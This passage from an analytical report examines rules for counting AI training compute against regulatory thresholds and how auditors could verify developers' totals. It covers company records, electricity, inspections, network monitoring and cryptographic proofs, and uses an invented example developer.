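| Safety training | Counted | Not mentioned | Left out if done only to reduce risks to society |

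### Discarded runs and experiments

Before they get a large model right, developers usually try designs at small scale, start runs that fail, and abandon versions that disappoint. The Forum leaves out discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The Commission similarly excludes compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that led to a more efficient training technique.

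The argument for counting this work is that the final model would have been worse without it. A developer that uses a lot of compute to find a better training recipe may need less for the final run, and a narrow count then makes its model look less advanced than it is. But experiments often serve several models at once. An auditor applying the broad rule would have to divide an experiment's compute between the current model and the next one, and the records may not show how to do so.

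A developer may discard part of a run and keep the rest. Suppose a run on 20,000 chips goes wrong, and the engineers return to a copy of the model saved five days earlier, discarding the parameter updates made since then. At the invented developer's rate, the chips used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in those five days. A hardware calculation over the whole period would include that compute, but a calculation from the tokens behind the final model would not. The rule should specify whether to count it, because the compute from five lost days at this scale is about a third of the EU's higher threshold.

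The Commission's exclusion for lessons learned by humans may also become harder to apply. If an AI system runs the experiments, interprets the results and adjusts the training recipe itself, it is debatable whether a human learned anything.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data are training examples that a model generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate them, including the compute for examples the developer rejected. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

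Counting only the tokens a developer keeps can greatly reduce the compute it reports for generating data. The invented developer used 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP to generate data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model as large as the developer's own could produce roughly 10 trillion tokens with that compute. If the developer kept one token in ten and counted only the compute for those, it would report 0.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

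The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell them apart from other public text. This is practical when a developer collects data from the internet, but read literally, the exception would let a developer remove its own synthetic data from the total by publishing them. A developer that buys data from another company may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The AI Office's draft allowed reasonable estimates in such cases, provided the developer documented its method.

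Synthetic data often come from a teacher model, whose outputs are used to train a student model in a technique called distillation. Suppose a teacher with 4 × 10^11 parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens for a student then takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student takes 2 × 10^24. The Commission's rule excludes the teacher's training, so the student's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. Under the broad rule, which includes the teacher's training, the total is 5.28 × 10^25, almost 19 times as much.

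Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that such gaps have grown because developers now rely more heavily on distillation, synthetic data and later training stages. These can take a lot of compute, but regulations often don't count them. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of total training compute.

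Including teacher models' compute can also count the same computation more than once. If one teacher trains five students, the broad rule adds the teacher's compute to all five totals. The sum of a developer's model totals could then exceed all the computation its chips ever performed, and an auditor would have to remove the duplicates before comparing that sum with the chip records.

### Models obtained from others

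A developer can save most of the cost of training by starting from an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The Commission requires the developer to count the compute used to produce any existing parameters that it builds into a new model. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer trains it further with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. Without this rule, the developer could report less than a fifth of the compute used to train its model.

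The developer may have to estimate the original model's compute if the model's maker never published the figure, and the auditor cannot inspect the maker's records. The guidelines also have separate tests for when a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's legal duties, so a cumulative total above a threshold does not by itself determine who must notify the Commission.

A developer may keep training its own model after release. The Commission treats everything the developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model and expects the developer to keep tracking its compute. A model can therefore cross a threshold months after launch, so a declared total needs a date. The Forum would ask developers to report only the best variant of each underlying model in a fixed period, such as six months. This saves paperwork, but the auditor would have to check which variant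 was the best.

### Work done only to reduce risks

Including safety work in a compute total can discourage developers from doing that work. A developer just below a threshold might skip a round of training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the extra compute would bring new legal duties. The broad rule avoids this by exempting work done only to reduce risks to society.

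The Commission's compute total excludes purely diagnostic model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. But it includes all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which would cover training a model to refuse harmful requests.

The word "only" limits the exemption to projects with no other purpose. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes a better product, so that compute would count towards the total. An auditor would need evidence of what each project was for, and developers would have a strong reason to describe mixed projects as safety work. The label would lower their compute total and, if they also used it in their accounts, raise the share they claim to spend on safety. The invented developer could bring its broad total of 1.015 × 10^26 below 10^26 by relabelling just over 1.5 × 10^24,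 or about 1.5 percent, as exempt.

### The invented developer's totals

The developer used 4.15 × 10^25 FLOP on its main run, 1.2 × 10^25 on discarded runs, 0.8 × 10^25 on synthetic data and 4.0 × 10^25 on experiments. We assume that the synthetic data are private, that only people, not models, learned from the discarded runs and experiments, and that none of the work qualifies for the safety exemption.

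| Count | Calculation (in units of 10^25 FLOP) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Main run only, the Forum's rule if synthetic data do not count | 4.15 | 4.15 × 10^25 |
| European Commission's cumulative rule | 4.15 + 0.8 | 4.95 × 10^25 |
| Broad rule | 4.15 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 4.0 | 1.015 × 10^26 |

The broad total is almost two and a half times the narrow one. It also exceeds 10^26, the threshold at which duties begin in California and New York, but this does not mean that those states' laws cover the developer. Each law has its own counting rule, and a developer cannot compare a total calculated under one rule with a threshold written for another. California's definition, for example, does not mention experiments or discarded runs.

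The 30 percent margin cannot account for the difference either, because it covers uncertainty in measuring what the rule includes. A developer that omits the compute used for its synthetic data from an EU total leaves out 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 19 percent of the figure it reports. This is within the margin, but the developer knows about the omission and can correct it, so an auditor should treat it as a missing item rather than measurement error.

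### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known narrow count is a dollar figure from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that training its DeepSeek-V3 model had cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At $3 an hour, the same computation would have cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, but many readers took it as the cost of developing the model.

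The estimate also depends heavily on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in its main run. With only the active parameters, the model-based formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's 10^25 threshold. With all the parameters, it gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which overestimates the compute by a factor of about 18 and puts the model above the threshold.

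DeepSeek also used a teacher model, an internal model from its R1 series, to generate reasoning examples for DeepSeek-V3's final training stage. Its cost breakdown for V3 covers that model's training stages and has no separate entry for training the teacher. Under the Commission's rule, the total would include the compute used to generate private examples but not the compute used to train the teacher.

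Under a broader rule, the teacher's contribution is hard to calculate, because DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was built on V3's base model, the version before the final stage. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning that base model into R1 at $294,000. If the internal teacher was also built on that base model at a similar cost, including that cost would add about 5 percent to V3's reported figure. Adding the teacher's full cost, including the base model, would count the same pre-training twice and roughly double the figure.

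## Can an auditor confirm a compute total from company records?

An auditor can usually confirm that a developer's listed computing jobs add up to its declared total, but confirming that the developer listed every job is much harder. For both tasks, the auditor follows records the developer already keeps to pay its suppliers and run its chips, from the purchase of the hardware to the final FLOP figure.

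An auditor can work faster if the developer has already broken its total into parts, because otherwise the auditor has to do so. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that regulators require an itemized report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. If each line gave the type of chip, the chip-hours, the utilisation and the source of each number, the auditor could test the lines separately.

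### Chips that the developer owns or leases

A developer with its own data centers receives no bill for chip-hours, so the auditor must calculate how many were available. The upper limit is the number of chips multiplied by the hours since they entered service. Purchase invoices, lease contracts and delivery notes give quantities and dates. The hardware inventory should list the same chips by serial number and location.

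The auditor tests the inventory in two directions. They pick entries from the inventory and look for those chips in the data center, to find any that don't exist or are a different model with a different peak rate. They also pick chips in the data center or on suppliers' invoices and look for them in the inventory, to find omissions. Omitting even 1,000 chips for a year could hide 8.76 million chip-hours, or 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP at the invented developer's peak rate and utilisation, which is enough to train a model above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

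Leasing spreads the records across several companies. Under a new program called Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic also leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An auditor whose only contract is with the developer has no right to enter a partner's building or count its chips, so the developer would have to write that access into its leases.

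### Cloud invoices

For rented chips, the auditor adds up the invoices and then writes to each cloud provider without going through the developer. This test, called direct confirmation, catches altered and missing invoices. The auditor should ask about every account that the developer or its affiliates hold, because a provider's confirmation of one named account doesn't cover the others.

The auditor needs the provider to confirm chip-hours as well as dollars, because a fixed monthly fee is the same whether the chips train a model or sit idle. For example, SpaceX, which rents computing clusters to Anthropic, disclosed in its share-sale filing that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months (quoted in Willison 2026).

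SpaceX's filing is also a second public record of the same deal, but anyone comparing the two companies' figures has to check when each was recorded. The May terms come to roughly $45 billion. Forlini reports that further deals had raised the amount to as much as $120.5 billion by October. An auditor who overlooked the dates could mistake the difference of about $75 billion for a serious discrepancy.

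Cloud providers have business ties to AI developers that could bias what they tell an auditor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also supply it, buy its models and compete with it. A provider that has invested in a developer might prefer the developer to stay below a legal threshold. Even so, a false confirmation would require both companies to take part in the deception, and the provider would risk its own reputation for another company's benefit.

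Invoices usually follow calendar months, but training runs can start and finish at any time. The invented developer's main run used 480,000 chip-hours a day, so putting 15 days of it in the wrong period would misplace 7.2 million chip-hours, or just over 10^25 FLOP. In a cut-off test, the auditor takes the jobs that were running when a period began or ended and checks that each day of each job is counted in exactly one period. Legal thresholds apply to a model rather than a financial year, so the auditor needs the invoices from every period in which the developer worked on that model.

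### Job-scheduler logs

A job scheduler is software that assigns computing jobs to chips. Its log typically records who started each job, which chips it used, when it began and ended, and which project it belonged to. The auditor compares the hours in the log with the hours on the invoices, then checks whether the labels on a sample of jobs are correct.

A simple random sample of jobs works badly because a log can contain many small jobs and a few very large ones. If one of 200,000 jobs is a mislabelled training run, a sample of 300 has a 0.15 percent chance of including it. Financial auditors often handle the same problem by giving large payments a greater chance of selection. A compute auditor can do this by drawing chip-hours at random and examining the jobs they belong to.

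Suppose the mislabelled run used 7 million of the 95 million chip-hours in the log. With 40 draws, the chance of hitting it at least once is

1 − (1 − 7/95)^40 ≈ 95 percent.

Splitting the run into a thousand smaller jobs would not protect the developer, because together the jobs would still account for the same share of the hours.

The auditor still has to recognize that the label is wrong. Developers write their own labels, so the auditor should check the job's code and output instead of relying on the label. A job that occupied thousands of chips for weeks and kept saving updated parameters was almost certainly training a model. A job labelled "research" is harder to classify. It could have been an experiment, which the European Commission's rule may leave out, or an early part of a run that the developer later continued, which the rule counts.

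Developers that use several cloud providers need some way to manage them together. Anthropic has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", which distributes work among four families of chips at different providers. A system like this could give the auditor a single company-wide list of jobs, but an error in the system could affect every total, so the auditor would still want to compare the list with each provider's records. The auditor also has to keep the hours for each chip type separate until converting them to FLOP, since an hour on a chip with twice the peak rate represents twice as many FLOP at the same utilisation.

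An auditor could learn a lot about a developer's research from these logs, so the developer may refuse to hand over copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This protects secrets reasonably well, but it slows the audit and leaves fewer people to notice a problem.

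### Training logs and the conversion to FLOP

A training log records the progress of one run, including how many tokens the model has processed and how long each step took. The auditor uses it to confirm the token count used in the model-based calculation (17 trillion for the invented developer's main run).

If the log recorded only 13 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 30 percent instead of about 40. The chips might have run more slowly than the developer claimed, in which case its total is too high. Or some of the hours might have gone to a different job, which the auditor would then need to identify.

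The auditor can also test utilisation by asking the developer to restart training from a saved copy of the model and run it for an hour. This would cost $40,000 on all 20,000 chips at $2 a chip-hour, compared with $57.6 million for the whole run. A single hour might be unusually fast or slow, so the auditor would use the times in the log to check how often the original run stalled.

The developer has no log of the compute used to generate synthetic data that it bought from another company. Casper and colleagues would accept a documented estimate, which the AI Office's draft would also allow. The auditor can confirm the payment and judge the estimation method, but that part of the total remains an estimate.

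### Reconciling 100 million chip-hours

A reconciliation compares two independent records of the same quantity and explains the difference. Cloud providers billed the invented developer for 100 million chip-hours. The developer declares 70.5 million for development and 24.5 million for serving customers, which leaves 5 million unexplained. The table applies 40 percent utilisation to all chip-hours for simplicity, although generating text usually has lower utilisation than training.

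| Item | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP at 40 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 28.8 | 4.15 × 10^25 |
| Discarded runs | 8.3 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 5.6 | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Experiments | 27.8 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| All development | 70.5 | 1.015 × 10^26 |
| Serving customers | 24.5 | 3.53 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 5.0 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Cloud providers' bills | 100.0 | 1.44 × 10^26 |

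Some gap is normal because developers also pay for hours when chips are waiting for work or broken, which produce no FLOP. If the auditor can show that idle chips account for 3 million of the missing hours, the other 2 million could have supplied at most 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at this utilisation.

As well as comparing the company's totals, an auditor should reconcile each cluster separately and check when the missing hours occur. Five million missing chip-hours look like ordinary idle time if they are scattered in short intervals between jobs, but like a training run if they are concentrated on 10,000 neighboring chips for three weeks.

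If the auditor cannot explain any of the 5 million hours, the gap is 5 percent of the bill, which an auditor who set materiality at 5 percent might accept. At 40 percent utilisation, those hours amount to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to train a separate model that crosses the EU threshold. A gap of 7 million hours, or 7 percent of the bill, would be about 10^25 FLOP, enough to train an undeclared model above the threshold.

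Even the 5 million missing hours could put a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the chips ran at 56 percent utilisation instead of 40, the missing compute would reach 10^25 FLOP. The missing compute could also belong to a model the developer declared. If the developer had reported a second, smaller model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, adding the missing compute would bring it to 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP.

The auditor should therefore set two materiality limits, one as a percentage of the declared total and the other as the amount of compute that would move any model across a legal threshold. The unexplained remainder should be below both, with some allowance for uncertainty about utilisation.

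The second limit is very demanding for large developers. At $2 a chip-hour, the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would have bought about 4.5 billion chip-hours. On chips like the invented developer's, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need 0.16 percent of them. If an auditor explained 99 percent of the hours, normally a good result, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for six such runs. These figures are only rough because Anthropic's real prices and chips differ. But whatever the exact figures, a fixed threshold becomes a smaller share of a developer's compute as the developer grows, and company-wide totals become less useful for finding a run of that size.

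### Why accuracy is easier to attest than completeness

A declared run has a name, dates, chips and a log, so the auditor can report any missing evidence as a finding. To look for an undeclared run, the auditor needs a list of all the compute the developer might have used, and the developer usually provides that list too.

The reconciliation solves part of this problem because it starts from the providers' bills. But it can only expose compute that nobody assigned to a category. If the developer labels 7 million chip-hours of training as serving customers, the unexplained gap remains 5 million. The 24.5 million chip-hours declared for serving customers are enough for three training runs of 10^25 FLOP. To test that figure, the auditor would compare it with the number of tokens customers received and with the rise and fall of demand during the day.

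Bills from suppliers the auditor doesn't know about will also be missing from the reconciliation. The auditor can search the developer's payments for companies that sell or lease compute. A list of contracts may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, gives a total for the company's contractual obligations. The total is $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, but it excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments. An auditor who took the list of suppliers only from the table of obligations could overlook a supplier whose contract has no fixed amount.

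Company records may also omit compute supplied by affiliates and partners, because some of it is never billed. A partner might train part of a model on its own chips and contribute the result. Casper and colleagues would treat separate legal entities that formally collaborate on a model as a single developer, so that they can't each stay below the threshold by dividing the compute. The auditor would then need records from all of them.

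An auditor can start from the finished model and work backwards. If the model's training log begins with parameters that already contain learned information, there must have been earlier training, and the auditor can ask who did it and where the records are. The auditor can ask the same questions about a large synthetic data set if the records show no job that generated it. This test can reveal missing compute behind a known model, but not a model that the developer has kept secret.

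An auditor could reasonably give a firm opinion on the listed runs and a narrower one on whether the list is complete, covering only named companies, accounts and data centers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding about compute could sensibly lapse when the company adds a data center or does another round of training. Evidence from outside the company could widen the opinion.

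### Greenhouse-gas assurance

Auditors already check companies' greenhouse gas emissions, which, like compute, are a physical total calculated from activity records. A company that burns natural gas, for example, reads its meters and multiplies the energy used by an emission factor. At roughly 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a million kilowatt-hours produce about 200 tonnes. The IAASB's standard for assurance on emissions statements is ISAE 3410, which it is due to replace with ISSA 5000, a broader sustainability standard.

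Chip-hours correspond to the meter reading in an emissions audit, and the peak rate multiplied by utilisation corresponds to the emission factor. In both cases, the auditor checks the meters or logs, recalculates the total, and looks for sites that the company left out. Both totals also depend on what the company chooses to include. A manufacturer has to decide whether to count its suppliers' emissions, much as a developer has to decide whether to count the compute used to produce data it bought.

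The conversion is easier for emissions than for compute, because the carbon in a standard fuel varies little and governments publish the conversion factors. The compute conversion depends on utilisation, which differs between training runs, and usually only the developer's staff have measured it. A compute auditor therefore has to test the conversion factor as carefully as the activity data.

Greenhouse-gas assurance suggests that accountants and engineers can audit a calculated physical total together. It is weaker evidence that such audits find serious errors, because many clean reports could mean either that companies measure their emissions well or that auditors miss mistakes. Only independent measurements of the same emissions can distinguish between the two.

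### What audited accounts add

Financial auditors already test whether a company has recorded what it owes its suppliers, and in the right period. A compute auditor could use that work to check the list of cloud providers and leases. But financial auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million at $2 a chip-hour, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. An error of that size would probably be immaterial in the accounts, but it could determine whether a model's developer has extra duties under EU law.

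Anthropic's prospectus illustrates how much accounts can reveal about compute. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, and the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic's share pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). That declaration does not mean that the SEC checked the numbers, and Anthropic warns on the cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

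The company's outside accountants do that check. SEC rules generally require a company going public to have its annual financial statements audited, but allow interim statements without a full audit. Anthropic's 2025 accounts therefore need an audit opinion, while its 2026 half-year and nine-month figures normally would not. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in the newsletter thezvi. For the first nine months of 2026, CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure. Even in an audited year, the opinion covers the financial statements and their notes, but not a compute figure that appears only elsewhere in a prospectus.

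The accounts separate the cost of serving paying customers from other spending but do not list training separately. Of the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared compute among these activities, so an outsider cannot recalculate the split.

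The draft prospectus gave no amount for safety research, which would presumably fall within research and development. The other two main costs Tom's Hardware describes are cost of revenue, and sales and marketing.

### Why dollars do not convert cleanly into FLOP

The price of a chip-hour depends on the chip and the contract. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term compute, which was significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year agreements. If the invented developer paid $4 an hour for 20 million of its 100 million chip-hours and $2 for the rest, its bill would be $240 million. Someone who divided that bill by $2 would get 120 million chip-hours and overstate the developer's compute by 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the EU threshold.

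Spending on compute can also differ from use. Anthropic recognizes compute expenses "as compute becomes available to us", and its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments even if it leaves the capacity unused. An expense in the accounts may therefore be for chips that sat idle. Infrastructure costs can also include storage and networking, which do none of the computation counted in a training total.

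A developer can even lower its costs while using more compute. Casper and colleagues point out that human-written data are expensive but take no compute, while model-generated data are cheap but take a lot. They recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, partly because each can serve as a check on the other. For example, when a developer buys access to another company's model, the auditor may have no reliable FLOP figure but can still confirm the price from an invoice.

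## What evidence of compute use does not depend on the developer?

To find a training run that a developer left out of all its records, an auditor needs evidence from another source, such as the chip seller, the electricity supplier, or devices attached to the hardware.

### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, distinguishes declared from undeclared compute. Declared compute is what the developer has reported, and the auditor checks whether the report is true. Any other compute is undeclared, and it may have run on chips the auditor knows about or on chips at a location the auditor doesn't know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly separates locating chips from checking that known chips are not training a large model.

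A developer can hide a run wherever the auditor is least likely to find it, so the chance of catching a hidden run is roughly the chance of finding it there. For example, if an auditor can verify every declared run with near certainty but has only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, it has about a 20 percent chance of catching a developer that builds one.

Baker and colleagues write about treaties between states, and cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check everything on its own. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.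 Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, inspections, suppliers' records and financial audits only as supplements, because a determined state could get around each of them.

The supplements are more useful to someone auditing a company than this ranking suggests, because they are available now, while the layers that depend on chips and sensors still need years of research.

### Chip sales and cloud customer records

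TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A few companies design and sell most of these chips, and a few cloud providers rent out the largest clusters. A regulator could ask all of these companies which developers they supplied. Their customer lists could reveal suppliers that a developer had not named, but the companies are unlikely to hand them over unless a law requires it.

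Sales records, which sellers keep rather than the developer, set an upper limit on chip-hours, as purchase invoices do. If sellers had delivered 25,000 chips to the invented developer and its inventory listed only 20,000, the other 5,000 could have supplied 7.2 million chip-hours during the 60 days of the main run, or about 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

Sales records do not show what happens to chips after the sale. Owners resell them, lend them to partners and move them between countries. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking a random sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, though they concede that it would be hard to begin tracking chips already in use.

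The US Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would make the Department of Commerce require location tracking for advanced chips that American companies export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, and the Senate's defense bill includes a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Location tracking would help find exported chips, but it would not show who rents them or what they compute.

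The UN board describes a proposal in which developers who use cloud computing would notify a government before a large training run, and the cloud provider would check for that notification before supplying the chips. The board considers this technically feasible and compares it to banks' identity checks. Sales and customer records already exist on a large scale, but using them to verify compute totals is still a proposal.

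### Electricity use

Electricity suppliers measure how much power a data center uses whether or not anyone audits its compute. The invented developer's main run used 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 1,440 hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, cooling included, then:

20,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 28 MW

28 MW × 1,440 hours ≈ 40 GWh

40 GWh ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 28.8 million chip-hours.

The electricity use matches the chip-hours that the developer declared for the run. It shows that the chips ran, but not what they computed, because serving customers for the same number of chip-hours could have used a similar amount of electricity.

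The check depends on the accuracy of the 1.4 kW per chip figure. If that figure comes from the developer, the auditor is still relying on the developer, so it would be better to measure a few racks or ask the manufacturer. A 10 percent error in either direction gives a range of about 26 to 32 million chip-hours. That gap of about 6 million chip-hours is nearly enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs 6.9 million chip-hours, or 9.7 GWh.

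The same run would be harder to notice at a larger site. A data center that draws 1 GW uses 1,440 GWh in 60 days, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would account for less than 1 percent of that. The auditor would also have to count the output of any on-site generators, because it does not appear on the supplier's bill.

Getting from electricity to FLOP is harder still. Utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, according to Baker and colleagues, and power use depends on the number format, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. One of their methods avoids converting power directly into FLOP. The auditor uses the meters only to count active chip-hours, then works out how many the declared work would have needed if it had run efficiently:

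chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (3,600 seconds × peak rate × assumed utilisation).

At 40 percent utilisation, the main run accounts for all 28.8 million chip-hours. But a cautious auditor might assume 50 percent, in case the developer understated its efficiency. The main run would then need only 23 million chip-hours, leaving 5.8 million, enough for another 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation. From these figures alone, the auditor cannot distinguish an honest developer whose engineers only achieved 40 percent from one that is hiding a run at the EU threshold.

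A record of each server's power use over time might show that a job labelled as serving customers was really training, because the two often draw power in different patterns. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but precise readings for each chip could require altering the servers. Baker and colleagues still list suitable sensors, and methods for interpreting their readings, as research problems.

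### Satellite images and outside estimates

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and infrared images can show whether a site is giving off heat. An analyst can use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a data center could draw, and from that how many chips it could hold. Epoch AI makes such estimates for many of the largest data centers, partly from satellite images and building permits.

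Uncertainty about the number of chips compounds uncertainty about their utilisation. Suppose an analyst estimates that the invented developer's site holds 20,000 chips, give or take 20 percent, and that utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent. The compute for 60 days is then between 2.5 × 10^25 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The analyst can conclude that the site could train a model well above the EU threshold, but cannot tell whether the developer left out the 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP that it used to generate synthetic data.

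The estimate also assumes that the analyst knows which chips are inside, that they ran the whole time and that one developer used them all. Many data centers have several tenants, and images do not identify them. Images also cannot rule out that the developer uses other sites. A data center can look like an ordinary industrial building, and developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters.

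### Site inspections

Besides comparing the chips with the inventory, inspectors can look for cables or generators that bypass the meters. They do not have to examine every chip. If 1 percent of inventory entries were false, checking 300 at random would find at least one false one about 95 percent of the time.

An inspection shows what was in one building on one day. To cover the time between visits, Baker and colleagues point to methods used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA installs tamper-evident cameras and inspects buildings during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. Cameras in a data center could show that nobody moved the chips, but not what the chips were doing.

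Inspectors have worked in nuclear and chemical plants for decades, mostly at sites that governments declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a member to demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member has ever done so. No comparable system exists for AI chips. For a company audit, access to a known data center is mainly a matter of law or contract. An inspector who finds 20,000 chips where the inventory lists 20,000 has evidence that does not depend on the developer's records.

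### Network monitoring

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. A network tap between servers can record how much data passes between them and when, and possibly what the data contain. If thousands of chips that the developer reported as serving customers exchanged data in the pattern of a single training run, the auditor would know to check that report.

The data include the developer's most valuable secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposes a way to keep them private. The tap calculates a hash, a short code that would change if the data changed. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the developer must load the matching data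 into an isolated set of computers. The computers repeat that piece of work and release only a result that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At $30,000 a chip, the invented developer's 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, so the equipment should cost less than $60 million, and ideally less than $6 million. These are targets, not measured costs, and the proposal is a working draft in which Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes.

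Taps between servers miss the traffic between chips inside the same server. Baker and colleagues expect that recording all of that traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Encrypted traffic is useless to the auditor unless the developer shares the key. A hardware fault can also cause a mismatch by changing a number and therefore its hash. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, because otherwise a cheater could blame every one on a malfunction.

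### Signed records from the chips

Chips could also log their own work. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could log each job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. An auditor could then tell if anyone had changed the log afterwards. The log could include the code and data as well as the number of operations, so it is potentially the most precise source of evidence.

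Precise records are useful only if the chip is secure. Intel reports that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws in chips they have already made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips would cost $120 billion. Signed records also cover only the chips that produce them, so they cannot rule out a cluster of older chips elsewhere.

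Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about a related feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this together, and Harack argues that others could use their approach at scale today. But the pilot ran safety tests on models and did not count the compute used to train them. Harack also limits the claim to commercial models, since a country like the United States or China might be able to break the protection with enough effort.

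### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a training run used less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP while keeping the model and its data secret. Until recently, this seemed to require far too much computation for large models. Baker and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 500,000 times the computation used in training.

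Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the overhead could be 2 to 10 percent, with the following procedure:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its training data and its starting parameters. This commits the developer to all three without revealing them.
2. During training, the chips calculate hashes of selected intermediate results, and the developer publishes these. Network taps separately hash the data passing between servers, which makes it harder to invent hashes for a run that never happened.
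3. The auditor picks a training step and some of its results at random. The developer repeats the step and produces a proof that the results match the published hashes and that the arithmetic is correct.

The auditor checks only a sample of the numbers in a result, but a fairly small sample is enough to find widespread changes. If 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will almost certainly include at least one wrong number. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the same sample will miss them all about 63 percent of the time.

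To verify a compute limit, the developer also commits to a maximum before training. Each proof then adds the FLOP for that step to a running total and shows that the total is still below the maximum. Suppose the invented developer's main run takes a million steps of 4.08 × 10^19 FLOP each, and the committed maximum is 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could run about 29,000 more steps, after which it could no longer produce a valid proof.

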